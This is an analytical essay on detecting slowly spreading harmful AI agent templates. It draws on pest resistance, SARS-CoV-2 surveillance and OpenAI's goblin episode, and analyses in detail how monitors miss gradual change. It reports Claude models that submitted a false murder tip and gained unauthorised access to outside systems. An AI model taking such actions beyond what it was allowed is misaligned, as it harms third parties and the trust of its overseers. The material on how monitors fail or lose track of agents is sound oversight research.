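The log-odds grow by s every week, so the time from prevalence p to 50% is

(1/s) ln((1−p)/p).

From 10%, the time left is 2.2/s. To complete the same remaining share of its rise, a template with s = 0.5 per week takes 4.4 weeks, one with s = 0.1 takes 22 weeks, and one with s = 0.01 takes 220 weeks, or more than four years.

The main objection to the argument about late detection is that the small advantage that keeps a variant rare for years also slows its spread after the alarm. If every alarm came at 10% frequency, the variants most likely to spread too fast for a response would be those with large advantages.

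The detection floor also depends on s, so not all alarms come at 10%. The table gives the lead time in weeks for the monitors described earlier, each checking 10,000 runs a week.

| Monitor | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery classifier, steady background | 12 | 68 | 800 |
| Flattery classifier, wandering background | 10 | 42 | 300 |
| Average honesty score, known background | 3 | 17 | 170 |
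| Average honesty score, 26-week moving baseline | 3 | 11 | no alarm |

At s = 0.01, background wander cuts the classifier's lead time by more than half, but this still leaves 300 weeks, or nearly six years. The objection therefore holds even when the background is fairly unstable.

The moving-baseline monitor gives the longest warning, about 11 weeks, when the selection coefficient s is near 0.09. Faster variants leave less time after the alarm, and the slowest trigger it only by chance.

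### The latest alarm that is still in time

The same arithmetic gives the highest prevalence at which an alarm can still be useful. Between the alarm and the countermeasure, the variant's log-odds grow by sR. They must still be below zero at the end, since zero corresponds to 50%. The alarm is therefore in time only if it comes at a prevalence below

1/(1 + e^(sR)).

| Response time (R) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
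|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 12% | 40% | 49% |
| 26 weeks | 2 in a million | 6.9% | 43.5% |
| 104 weeks | before it starts | 0.003% | 26% |

The two-day figure is roughly how long OpenAI took to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o. The 26-week figure is a guess at how long it might take to remove a template from many companies' libraries, which nobody seems to have measured.

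With R = 26 weeks, a monitor could miss the slow variant until more than two in five agents carried it, and the countermeasure would still take effect before a majority did. For the fast variant, the monitor would have to raise the alarm when the variant's share had barely doubled from its starting value. In the worked example, the classifier with a wandering background raises the alarm in week 96, when 1.5% of agents carry the template. The countermeasure takes effect in week 122, when 17% carry it. Premise 4 is therefore false in this example, because the countermeasure takes effect 16 weeks before a majority would carry the template.

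For the flattery classifier, the premise holds only for fast sweeps, with s above about 0.25 per week if the background is steady, or about 0.17 if it wanders.

The formula behind these numbers assumes that s and R are constant and that 50% is the level that matters. Someone who still finds the argument convincing can question these assumptions.

### Short generations

A "1% advantage" often means 1% per generation. A variant with that advantage needs 220 generations to grow from 10% to 50% of the population, so the calendar time depends on how often agents are copied or replaced. It takes 220 weeks with weekly generations, 31 weeks with daily ones and 1.3 weeks with hourly ones. With generations of three months to a year, the range Lo and Zhao assume for training and deployment cycles, it would take 55 to 220 years.

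In the hourly case, s is 1.68 per week. The rise from one in a million to a majority takes about eight weeks, and a monitor that samples weekly gets one or two readings between 10% and a majority. A response that takes 26 weeks would be far too late, but one that takes two days would still work if the alarm came before the share reached 38%.

This reply is correct, but it supports the argument only for populations that turn over quickly. People browsing a template library do not reconsider their choice every hour, but software might, for example if a coordinating agent launched helpers all day and reused the prompts that had scored best in the previous hour. The danger in that case comes from a large advantage per week, which looks small when expressed per generation.

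### A response that gets slower

A company can remove a template that a hundred people use by sending an email, but removal may take a long project once a third of its staff have built their work around it.

David Collingridge described this problem in 1980 as the "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, changing it is difficult. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, similarly says that change becomes slower and more expensive once applications and structures are entrenched. Genus and Stirling review the idea in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

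Late alarms are worse when response time grows with prevalence. Suppose the response time R is 10 weeks plus 2 weeks for every percentage point of prevalence at the alarm. For s = 0.1, the latest useful alarm then falls from 27% prevalence (with R fixed at 10 weeks) to 7.5%. For s = 0.01, it falls only from 48% to 32%, so an alarm for the slower variant can still come at a much higher prevalence and be useful.

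The reply is stronger if dependence builds up with time as well as prevalence, because people have had longer to build on a slow variant by the time the alarm comes. Suppose R is proportional to the time since the variant appeared. The lead time and R are then both proportional to 1/s, so s cancels from their ratio. An alarm at 10% comes too late if R is more than about 19% of the time the variant has already been spreading, whether that time is two years or twenty. Under this assumption, the share of the rise that is left does determine the outcome, and a slow sweep is no easier to stop than a fast one.

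R probably doesn't keep growing in proportion to how long a tool has been in use for decades on end. At s = 0.01, the template takes 1,162 weeks to reach 10%, and R would have to exceed 220 weeks for an alarm at that point to be too late. A company may need a year to replace a tool it has used for five years, but it probably won't need four years to replace one it has used for twenty. Companies also replace software for other reasons in the meantime, and each replacement is a chance to drop the template.

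Disagreement may slow a response more than technical dependence does. *Social Control of Technological Risks* contrasts Collingridge's emphasis on the order of events with a later account by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, which represents uncertainty explicitly. Uncertainty is a serious obstacle with a slow sweep because the evidence at the alarm may be no more than a flagged share somewhat above its usual range, and a company that profits from the template can attribute the difference to new customers or a new classifier. Waiting for better evidence uses up the lead time. A year of argument still leaves time to respond when s = 0.01, but it exceeds the 42 weeks available when s = 0.1.

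### Harm before a majority

A majority is a convenient milestone, but nothing special has to happen at 50%. If serious harm begins when prevalence reaches H, the latest useful alarm comes at

1/(1 + ((1−H)/H) e^(sR)).

With H = 10% and R = 26 weeks, the alarm must come by the time the template reaches 7.9% for s = 0.01, or 0.8% for s = 0.1. In the worked example, the classifier with a steady background raises the alarm at 0.11%, which is early enough. With a wandering background, it raises the alarm at 1.5%, only 20 weeks before the template reaches 10%, so the response is six weeks late.

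Very slow variants can also reach the harmful level before the alarm in this way. At s = 0.001 per week, the monitor cannot distinguish the template from the wandering background until the template reaches about 16%, which is already above the harmful level, so a shorter response time would not help.

Some harms have no threshold at all. If every week with a flattering agent does a little damage, the total depends on how many carriers there have been and for how long. In a population of N agents, the number of carrier-weeks up to prevalence p is

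(N/s) ln(1/(1−p)).

If N is a million and the background wanders, people have spent about 150,000 agent-weeks with the template by the time of the alarm when s = 0.1, and about 4.8 million, or 32 times as many, when s = 0.01. The difference comes partly from the later alarm and partly from the slower rise.

A slow sweep leaves more time to prevent a majority, but people are using the variant throughout that time, which the calendar objection does not address. The harm also continues after the countermeasure takes effect. If the response in the worked example only reverses the advantage, to −0.1 per week, the template needs another 26 weeks to fall from 17% back to 1.5%, its share when the alarm came. Deleting every copy would be quicker, provided somebody can find them all.

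Whether late detection matters depends on the harm. A slightly flattering assistant might do very little damage in a week, so a long rise would be tolerable. An agent that occasionally confirms a delusion could do serious damage even at 1% of the population.

### An advantage that grows

An advantage that grows with prevalence shortens the lead time. In the earlier example, colleagues' choices raise the advantage from 0.1 per week to 0.3 per week at 50% prevalence. With R = 26 weeks, this lowers the highest prevalence at which an alarm is still useful from 6.9% to 1.9%.

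An alarm at 1.5% would leave about 28 weeks, which is just enough time to respond. The people responding would probably not know how little time they had. If they extended the growth so far in a straight line, they would expect 42 weeks and might plan a response that took 35.

For a slow variant to outrun the same response starting from 10%, its advantage would have to average about 8.5 times its original 0.01 between 10% and 50%. People copying their colleagues seem unlikely to produce such a large increase. The advantage of selfish agents in Chassang's model does grow that steeply, but their share shrinks while they are rare, so they could not have risen slowly from one in a million.

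A growing advantage is therefore a good reason to leave a safety margin. It makes premise 4 true for variants that were already fairly fast, but it does so for slow variants only if the advantage grows enormously.

### Getting used to the change

OpenAI's first count of goblins was clear but alarmed nobody. The same may happen with other clear measurements if people compare today's agents only with those they remember from last year.

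Suppose staff can measure the share of flattering agents exactly, but react only when it is at least 20 percentage points higher than a year earlier. In the worked example they react in week 124, which leaves 14 weeks. At s = 0.03 they have about 33 weeks, close to the longest lead time this rule can give. Below about s = 0.016, the share never rises by 20 points within a year, so staff never react, and the template spreads to the entire population even though they can measure its spread.

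Habituation resembles the moving baseline because both involve comparing the present with a recent past that the variant has already changed. Habituation is the best reply to the calendar objection because it removes the alarm altogether, and only for slow sweeps. The other assumptions shorten a slow sweep's lead time or lengthen the response, but a slow sweep usually leaves enough time anyway.

In principle, staff who have got used to gradual change could easily correct for it by comparing this year's agents with written records of those from five years ago. However, old readings are hard to interpret when the background keeps shifting, and after five years people may sincerely prefer the agents they now have. They would then be accepting the change, and it is debatable whether that counts as a failure to detect it.

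### Delays measured in 2026

Several incidents at Anthropic show how long a company can take to notice something its own models have done. They were single events, not selective sweeps, so they give values for the delay before an alarm and the speed of the response, but not for the growth of a variant.

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model was running a test on randomly selected websites. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that it wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description in the area". The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

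Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and stopped the automated testing. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, so detection accounted for most of the 81-day delay. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

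Another set of incidents took longer to find. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents it had found dated from April.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed an incident because the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that also turned out to have had internet access. In August the company found this fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The wider search found the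 same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

In these cases, staff stopped the tests within a day or so of learning of the problem, while the search had taken between ten weeks and about seven months. R can therefore be very short within a single company, which counts against premise 4. But a template in many libraries has no single owner who could stop it.

A delay in noticing also uses up lead time. If a reading that should have raised the alarm goes unnoticed for d weeks, it must come at a prevalence of at most 1/(1 + e^(s(R+d))) to leave the R weeks the response needs. With R = 26 weeks and the 72-day delay of the Philadelphia case, this limit falls from 6.9% to 2.6% for s = 0.1, but only from 43.5% to 41% for s = 0.01. A seven-month delay would leave the worked example with about 12 of its 42 weeks, less than half of what the response needs.

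It is unclear whether a slow trend would take more or less time to find than these events did. A trend leaves traces in thousands of transcripts, while a false murder tip is in only one among millions. But the tip is plainly wrong once somebody reads it, whereas the transcripts that show a trend may all look normal.

### What reporting deadlines cover

Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are short by comparison. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* starts that period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within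 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These periods all begin after someone has noticed something. If California's and New York's deadlines had applied to the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's and missed New York's, but neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery. At s = 0.1, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 19% in the 12 days between the two deadlines and 2.8-fold in 72 days.

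Ghaffary reports that, after the October disclosures, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. That requirement also concerns incidents.

A slow sweep might never count as an incident. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* limits the term to four kinds of event, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, "arising from a single incident". A slow rise in flattery would not qualify. The template library would probably fall outside the law anyway, because the duty to report applies to companies that train very large models.

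New York's law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another agreed schedule, whether or not there has been an incident. Every three months would be often enough for the worked example, in which the number of carriers per non-carrier grows 3.7-fold in that time. But the summaries cover only risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, so a template that strangers copy from one another would not appear in them.

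## Three cases in which a rising variant was watched

Nobody has tracked a value through a population of AI agents, so the argument about late detection has to be tested on records of other changes. Good records exist for pesticide resistance in pests, variants of SARS-CoV-2, and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. People eventually noticed all of these changes, so the records show how late they noticed, but not how often a slow change goes unnoticed.

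### Pesticide resistance

A pesticide kills most of the insects, weeds or fungi it reaches. The few that survive leave resistant descendants, so every application selects for resistance. Brent (1986), in *Detection and Monitoring of Resistant Forms*, made an argument about these pests that is nearly the same as the four-premise argument about AI agents.

Brent puts the lowest detectable frequency of resistance at about 1 in 100, or perhaps 1 in 1,000, because finding anything rarer would take an impractical number of samples. If an application normally leaves 10% of the pests alive, resistance reaches that level only one or two applications before control obviously fails. Brent warns that for some pests this may be too late to do anything in the area concerned.

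A calculation gives similar numbers if resistant pests always survive an application, 10% of susceptible pests survive, and both kinds breed equally well afterwards. Each application multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible pests by ten. If 1% are resistant at first, the share rises to 9% after one application and 50% after two. Those two applications leave 11% and 18% of the pests alive, which a farmer could easily blame on the weather. The third leaves 55% alive. If only 1 in 1,000 are resistant at first, the same rise takes one more application.

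Selection this strong corresponds to s ≈ 2.3 per application. The flattering template, at 0.1 per week, needs 23 weeks to make as much progress as the pest makes in one application. When either variant reaches 1%, two thirds of the time it takes to rise from one in a million to a majority has passed. The pest then needs two more applications to reach a majority, while the template needs 46 more weeks.

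Brent's field records include both fast and slow cases. Cucumber mildew in Dutch glasshouses became resistant to the fungicide dimethirimol so quickly that most monitoring came after growers had complained, and the only remedy was to withdraw the product. Resistance in British barley mildew built up more slowly and unevenly. Surveys came before any major failure, and growers either already had a strategy for avoiding resistance or adopted one after seeing the results.

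Potato blight's resistance to the fungicide metalaxyl surged in the Netherlands but rose gradually in Britain. Brent attributes such differences partly to how intensively growers use a fungicide and whether they use anything else, so the lead time depends partly on the users.

Brent also describes conditions under which a late first detection can still leave time to act. Some pests breed only once or twice a year. Some resistant forms are otherwise less fit, so their numbers fluctuate instead of climbing steadily. Resistance can also build up in steps, through partly resistant forms, and the pesticide loses its effect gradually. These exceptions are consistent with the main objection to the argument about AI agents, that variants spreading slowly before the alarm usually spread slowly after it.

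However, a slow rise helps only if somebody is looking. In the United States, farmers discovered weeds resistant to triazine herbicides after ten years of widespread use, when they saw that the chemicals had stopped working. Monitoring mainly confirmed what they had seen.

### How well pest monitoring works

Also in 1986, the entomologists Roush and Miller considered how large a sample a monitoring programme needs. *Insights from agriculture for the management of insecticide resistance in disease vectors* (Sternberg and Thomas, 2017) cites their proposed practical limit, which is that a programme must be able to detect resistant individuals at a frequency of 1% or lower. Roush and Miller also preferred tests that separate resistant insects from susceptible ones to tests that measure a population's average tolerance.

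The usual average measure of resistance is the dose that kills half of a sample. Suppose ten times that dose kills about 98% of susceptible insects. If 1% of the insects are completely resistant, the dose that kills half the sample rises by only 1.5%, far too little to measure reliably. Even when 10% are resistant, it rises by only 17%.

A "diagnostic" dose, chosen to kill every susceptible insect, works much better. Any survivor is then resistant, and if 1% of insects are resistant, a sample of about 300 is usually enough to find one. If the dose spares even 1% of the susceptible insects, it takes a sample of about 900 for the resistant survivors to raise the total three standard deviations above the number expected without resistance. The flattery classifier likewise works better than the average honesty score, but its false alarms make a rare variant harder to detect, just as susceptible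 survivors do.

Real programmes can fall well short of the 1% target. The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* covers the pests of a genetically modified maize that makes its own insecticide. For the European corn borer, the monitoring could detect resistance genes only at a frequency of 5.7% or more, while the recommended detection limit was 3%. The company responsible had trouble finding enough larvae in the fields and keeping them alive long enough to test.

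Resistant insects may also cluster together. Shah, Worner and Chapman (2012), in *Determination of the influence of dispersion pattern of pesticide-resistant individuals*, simulated a population in which 1% of individuals were resistant. When these were scattered at random, 300 samples gave a 95% chance of finding one, but it took 6,000 when they were clustered and the samples came from regularly spaced points. Clustering did not affect simple random sampling. An AI agent template that spreads by personal recommendation probably clusters too, so a monitor that checks a fixed set of customers could miss it.

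Resistance can also go undetected when it is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of a gene to survive the test dose. The Insecticide Resistance Action Committee (IRAC), a pesticide industry group, discusses this case in its guidance *Overview of Insect Resistance Monitoring for Insecticides* (2022). If one gene copy in ten is the resistant kind and insects mate at random, only one insect in 100 survives the test. By the time the test finds resistance, the gene has probably begun to spread rapidly. IRAC adds that most insecticide resistance is not recessive.

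A trait in AI agents could similarly depend on two components, even though agents do not mate. Suppose a template produces flattery only when it runs on one model. If a tenth of agents use the template, and a tenth of those run on that model, 1% of agents flatter because of the template. If the rest of the template's users then switched to that model, the share would rise to 10% without any more agents copying the template.

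### Settling the response before the alarm

Brent recommends that pesticide manufacturers act before there is any warning of resistance. One or two years before sales begin, they should develop test methods, measure how sensitive the pests are, assess the risk of resistance and decide how farmers should use the product. Monitoring is then used to check whether the strategy works, which is easier than providing a warning. Brent recommends routine surveys only where the risk is high or the product is especially important, because they are expensive and often find nothing.

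Brent knew of only one case in which test results directly guided individual growers. The United Fruit Company and the chemical company du Pont advised banana growers in Central America to test for resistant fungal spores every month and postpone using the fungicide benomyl if more than 5% of spores were resistant. That threshold was easy to measure because it was five times Brent's higher detection floor, and growers didn't have to debate what a high reading meant because the advice already specified the response.

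Three decades later, Sternberg and Thomas similarly judged that monitoring has been better at documenting failures than at preventing them. A West African programme against river blindness, a disease spread by black flies, rotated its insecticides on a schedule fixed in advance. A review they cite found that such schedules generally do better than switching after resistance appears. Sternberg and Thomas suggest using monitoring to decide which insecticides belong in the rotation, but not when to switch between them.

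This experience supports premise 4 where selection is strong. It most closely resembles the situation of AI agents when a control measure causes the selection. Suppose a template library runs a monthly scan that deletes 90% of flattering templates, but one wording always escapes it. Each scan makes that wording ten times as common relative to the other flattering templates, much as spraying raises the share of resistant pests. The template in the worked example, by contrast, spreads because users like it, so it has an advantage even in a library with no scan.

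### Sequencing SARS-CoV-2

Virus variants are better suited to direct counting because the genome sequence that identifies a variant always spreads with it. SARS-CoV-2 picks up small copying errors as it passes from person to person, so a laboratory can read the virus's genome to tell which lineage an infection belongs to.

Wohl and colleagues, whose sampling formula gives the chance of seeing a carrier, also considered a variant that starts at one in 10,000 infections. Its log-odds grow by 0.1 per day, or 0.7 per week, seven times the rate in the worked example, and it passes 1% of infections on day 47. For a 95% chance of finding it before then, laboratories must sequence 196 samples a week, or 28 a day.

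Fewer sequences are enough if the variant produces more virus in infected people, because tests then miss fewer of its infections and more of its samples are good enough to sequence. In Wohl and colleagues' example, an infection with the variant is about 1.4 times as likely as any other to end up in the sequence data, and 21 sequences a day are enough. Finding the variant sooner takes many more sequences. Without this advantage, finding it within 30 days takes 158 a day, because its prevalence is then only 0.2%.

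If the flattering template had a marker, a monitor would need to check only about 30 agents a week for a 95% chance of finding it before it reached 1%. The template spreads a seventh as fast as the virus variant, so the monitor has seven times as many weeks to find it.

#### Finding a lineage and measuring its growth

Moreno, Brock-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Geospatial and demographic patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread in Massachusetts*, could check such calculations against more than 130,000 genomes collected between November 2021 and January 2023. They simulated smaller surveillance programmes to see when each would have found five lineages of the Omicron variant. A programme sequencing 100 genomes a week would, more than half the time, find a new lineage before it reached 1%. With 500 a week, the chance was above 95% for four of the five lineages. The fifth, BA.1, was the first Omicron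 lineage and rose so fast that no amount of sequencing would have found it in time.

These figures apply to lineages that scientists had already identified, and they describe a single sighting, which does not show that a lineage is spreading. Moreno and colleagues also asked how soon after a lineage reached 3% a programme could be 95% confident that its share was growing. For BA.1, 300 genomes a week were enough to establish this within 14 days. BA.5 grew more slowly, and establishing this within 21 days took at least 400 genomes a week.

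Fourteen days may be too long. At a growth rate of 0.35 per day, which other researchers have used for Omicron, a variant goes from 3% to a majority in about ten days. A programme that needed all fourteen days would confirm the growth only after the variant had become dominant.

The flattering template would take longer to confirm but would leave much more time before it reached a majority. With a marker and 400 checks a week, monitoring that began when the template was at 3% would typically need about seven weekly samples to establish that it was growing. The template would then be at a little over 5% and still 29 weeks from a majority. With the 10,000 weekly checks of the worked example, about three samples would be enough.

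#### Testing before sequencing

Laboratories can sequence only infections that testing has found. *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs* (Han, Toporowski and colleagues, 2023) simulated epidemics in a population modelled on Zambia's. Low- and middle-income countries averaged 27 tests per 100,000 people a day, compared with more than 800 in rich countries. In the simulations, raising the rate from 27 to 100 brought forward the first sample of a new variant by at least a week. Sequencing a larger share of the positive tests also helped, but made little difference beyond about 10%.

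At the growth rates Han and colleagues used, the ratio of variant infections to other infections nearly triples in a week for Alpha, an earlier variant, and grows almost twelvefold for Omicron. When scientists detected Omicron in South Africa in November 2021, it had probably been spreading for six to eight weeks. By the middle of that month, it caused more than 80% of infections in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg. South Africa was doing 51 tests per 100,000 people a day, one of the highest rates in Africa.

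Slow laboratories add to the delay. Han and colleagues report that the average time from sample to sequence across Africa fell from about 170 days in 2020 to about 30 in 2021. In 30 days, a variant with Alpha's growth rate grows 90-fold relative to its rivals. The flattering template gains about 50% in the same period, so people monitoring slow variants can wait a month for results.

Roster, Kissler and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance strategies for the detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants across epidemiological contexts*, modelled New York City and found that extra sequencing capacity sped up detection more than extra tests did. This may be compatible with the Zambia result, because the scarcer resource probably limits the whole system, and that resource may differ between the two places. In the New York model, sampling the places where a variant was likely to emerge helped most. In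 Massachusetts, Moreno and colleagues found that three of four lineages reached half of all cases in colleges 4 to 13 days before they did elsewhere.

For AI agents, a logged run that somebody may inspect is equivalent to a positive test. A company could examine all of its own logs and still miss a template that people mostly run on their own computers.

#### A marker that nobody could yet interpret

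Alpha's rise in England shows that a marker may not be enough. A widely used laboratory test looked for three pieces of the virus's genetic material, and a mutation in Alpha made the test miss one. Results came back within a day or two, so the share of positive tests with this gap tracked Alpha's spread almost as it happened.

*Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Cavallaro, Dyson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first Alpha genome in Britain's sequence data dates from September 20, 2020, and that Alpha caused about 5% of cases by early November. Authorities designated it a variant of concern on December 18, and by the end of January it caused more than 95% of cases. If the log-odds of its share rose linearly between the November and January figures, Alpha would have caused about half of all cases on December 18.

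At that rate of growth, an alarm at 5% would have left about six weeks before the variant became dominant. But in November nobody knew what the gap in the test results meant for the epidemic. Cavallaro and colleagues later found early signals in the same data by comparing each district's recent results with those predicted from its past results. They doubt that the test data alone could have raised an early alarm at the time.

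England responded quickly once the alarm came, introducing stricter local restrictions on December 21 and a national lockdown on January 6, but Alpha still took over. Restrictions like these reduce infections with every variant, which can save lives, but they do not necessarily remove one variant's advantage over another.

A marker also makes forecasting easy once its meaning is known. *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 dissemination* followed the same gap in Portuguese test results, and a weaker form in which the test detected the missing piece late. The odds that a positive test showed either sign grew by 90% a week, which gives s ≈ 0.64 per week. In the third week of January 2021, 24.7% of positive tests showed one of the two signs, and extending the straight line gave a share of up to 68% three weeks later. Over the same period, the flattering template would rise from 24.7% to only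 31%.

Viruses resemble AI agents in that most copies are nearly identical and a small advantage can compound for months. But people do not choose a virus variant because they like it, as they do with a template. A virus's ancestry can also be traced through its genome, while a template that a user rewrites in fresh words carries no trace of its origin. AI companies have one advantage over health authorities, which is that they can delete a template from a library once they identify it and leave the rest alone.

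### ChatGPT's goblins

The OpenAI goblin case is the only one of the three that involves AI. OpenAI's first check began after complaints that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this alarmed no one. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase, and a second investigation began to uncover the cause.

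Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful was only part of the explanation. OpenAI found that the reward score meant to encourage the Nerdy style in training also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than other answers to the same problems.

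The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction as in Nerdy answers. Some of the model's own answers then became training material, which could strengthen the habit further. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

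OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban became public when OpenAI posted Codex's instructions online, where it appeared twice.

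#### What kind of selection this was

In this case, training rewards selected for talk about goblins across successive releases. No agent that talked about goblins won users from agents that did not, so the case provides no evidence that a rare agent variant can rise to a majority through copying.

This case is better evidence about noticing and responding. A 175% increase multiplies a rate by 2.75, which for something rare adds about 1.0 to the log-odds. The flattering template needs ten weeks to gain as much. OpenAI measured a change of that size within a single release, so the statistical part of premise 3 failed in this case. OpenAI also reasonably judged the level harmless, since an occasional mention of goblins hurts nobody. But because of that judgement, the cause remained in place while the company trained another model.

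Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to count. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that anyone can search for the word, while the same kind of training could produce habits with no telltale word, such as avoiding certain contradictions. Users had originally complained about overfamiliarity, which is much closer to flattery than goblins are, but a word search can measure it only through phrases that happen to accompany it.

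### Marker, generation time and response

The table compares the three cases. The growth figure for pests assumes, as before, that 10% of susceptible pests and all resistant ones survive each application.

| | Resistant pests | SARS-CoV-2 variants | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Survival of a test dose, or a known mutation | Genome sequence | The word itself |
| Generation time | From days to a year | About 5 days | One model release, often a few months |
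| Growth relative to rivals | Tenfold per application | 1.9-fold per week (Alpha in Portugal) | 2.75-fold in one release |
| Main response | Change or withdraw the pesticide | Restrict contact between people | Retire the personality, change the training |

The goblin figure compares mentions with earlier mentions, because the model had no rival variants in the sense that a virus does.

A marker was most useful when people already knew what it tracked. In England, the gap in the test results was visible for weeks before anyone understood its importance. OpenAI counted goblins months before it connected them with a reward. In pests, a molecular test can find a rare mutation, but IRAC warns that it will miss resistance from a different gene. A list of known flattering templates would have the same weakness, since it would miss a template that flatters in a new way.

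Short generations make late detection more dangerous, as with BA.1 in Massachusetts. But long generations can slow the response as well as the variant's spread. Health authorities could act against a virus within days, whatever its generation time. OpenAI could retire a personality without retraining anything, but it had to train another model to remove the habit from the weights. If a trait is in the weights and a new model takes 16 weeks, R is at least 16 weeks. At s = 0.1 per week, the alarm must then come before prevalence reaches about 17%. A trait in a prompt has no such minimum, because anyone who controls the prompt can edit it in an afternoon.

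The cases also differ in what happens once people respond. Brent notes that highly resistant pests are often less fit than others without the pesticide, so withdrawing it can put them at a disadvantage. The flattering template would keep its advantage for as long as users preferred it. To make it less common, a library would have to find and delete its copies, including those that users had reworded.

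## What early warning would require

An alarm gives early warning if its lead time is longer than the response time, R. The flattery classifier works only because someone thought to look for flattery. If R is 26 weeks, it gives early warning in the worked example, even when the background wanders, but not when s = 0.5 per week.

Much of what is missing is better records, and an experiment on yeast shows how much good records can reveal.

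### Lineage markers

In *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking* (2015), Levy, Blundell and colleagues inserted about 500,000 different DNA barcodes into genetically identical yeast cells. Each barcode was a random string of 20 DNA letters that a cell passed to all its descendants. The researchers then grew populations of about 100 million cells for about 168 generations and regularly sequenced the barcodes to measure each lineage's share of the population.

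Most lineages shrank. About 5% grew faster than chance and measurement error could explain, which meant they had gained a beneficial mutation. In one of two parallel experiments, the researchers found about 25,000 such lineages, most still extremely rare. They could detect these lineages without knowing which gene had changed or what the mutation did.

A template library could do the same by giving each new template a random identifier that every copy keeps. A monitor could then count the carriers of every template, including templates with traits nobody has thought to test. False alarms and background wander would not affect these counts.

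A marker must not affect how well its carriers spread. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues checked that inserting barcodes did not change how well their yeast grew (*High-throughput analysis of adaptation using barcoded strains of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, 2020). A visible "registered" badge on a template might fail this test, since people may prefer to copy templates that have one.

Markers must also distinguish an edited agent from others built on the same template. A mutation in Levy and colleagues' yeast began in one cell of a lineage, and they could detect it only once its descendants stood out from the unmutated cells with the same barcode. If 10,000 agents share a template and one user adds a flattering instruction, the edited version takes 92 weeks to become half of that family at s = 0.1 per week. Each edited version therefore needs a new identifier and a record of its parent. *Self-Aware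 Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a speculative design for personal agents, includes signed lineages and a new identity for every derived agent.

Lineage counts can still miss a change that happens in many lineages at once. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market that fined agents for wrong answers. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, but the leading founding lineage made up only 47% of the final agents on average, compared with 32% in the control runs, because several lineages had improved in parallel. A monitor that tracked only lineages would have recorded a modest shift despite the large change in behaviour, so early warning would also require testing behaviour.

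Users can also lose an identifier by rewording a template. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden marks in agents' prompts and code survive automated tools that repeatedly rewrite an agent to improve its scores. Nobody told the tools to remove the marks, but one published mark disappeared from all 12 copies and another survived in only 5 of 12. A new mark, designed to survive rewriting, was still detectable from the behaviour of 62 of 76 rewritten copies. Its survival depended heavily on which model did the rewriting, and it offers little protection against someone who knows how it works. A library that controls copying would do better to record each copy's parent at the time of copying.

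### Random samples from each setting

Libraries already count downloads, but *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* warns that people can manipulate downloads and votes. A random sample of agent runs measures what people actually use. If the monitor records the lineage and setting of each run, it can also distinguish a lineage's growth from a change in the mix of customers.

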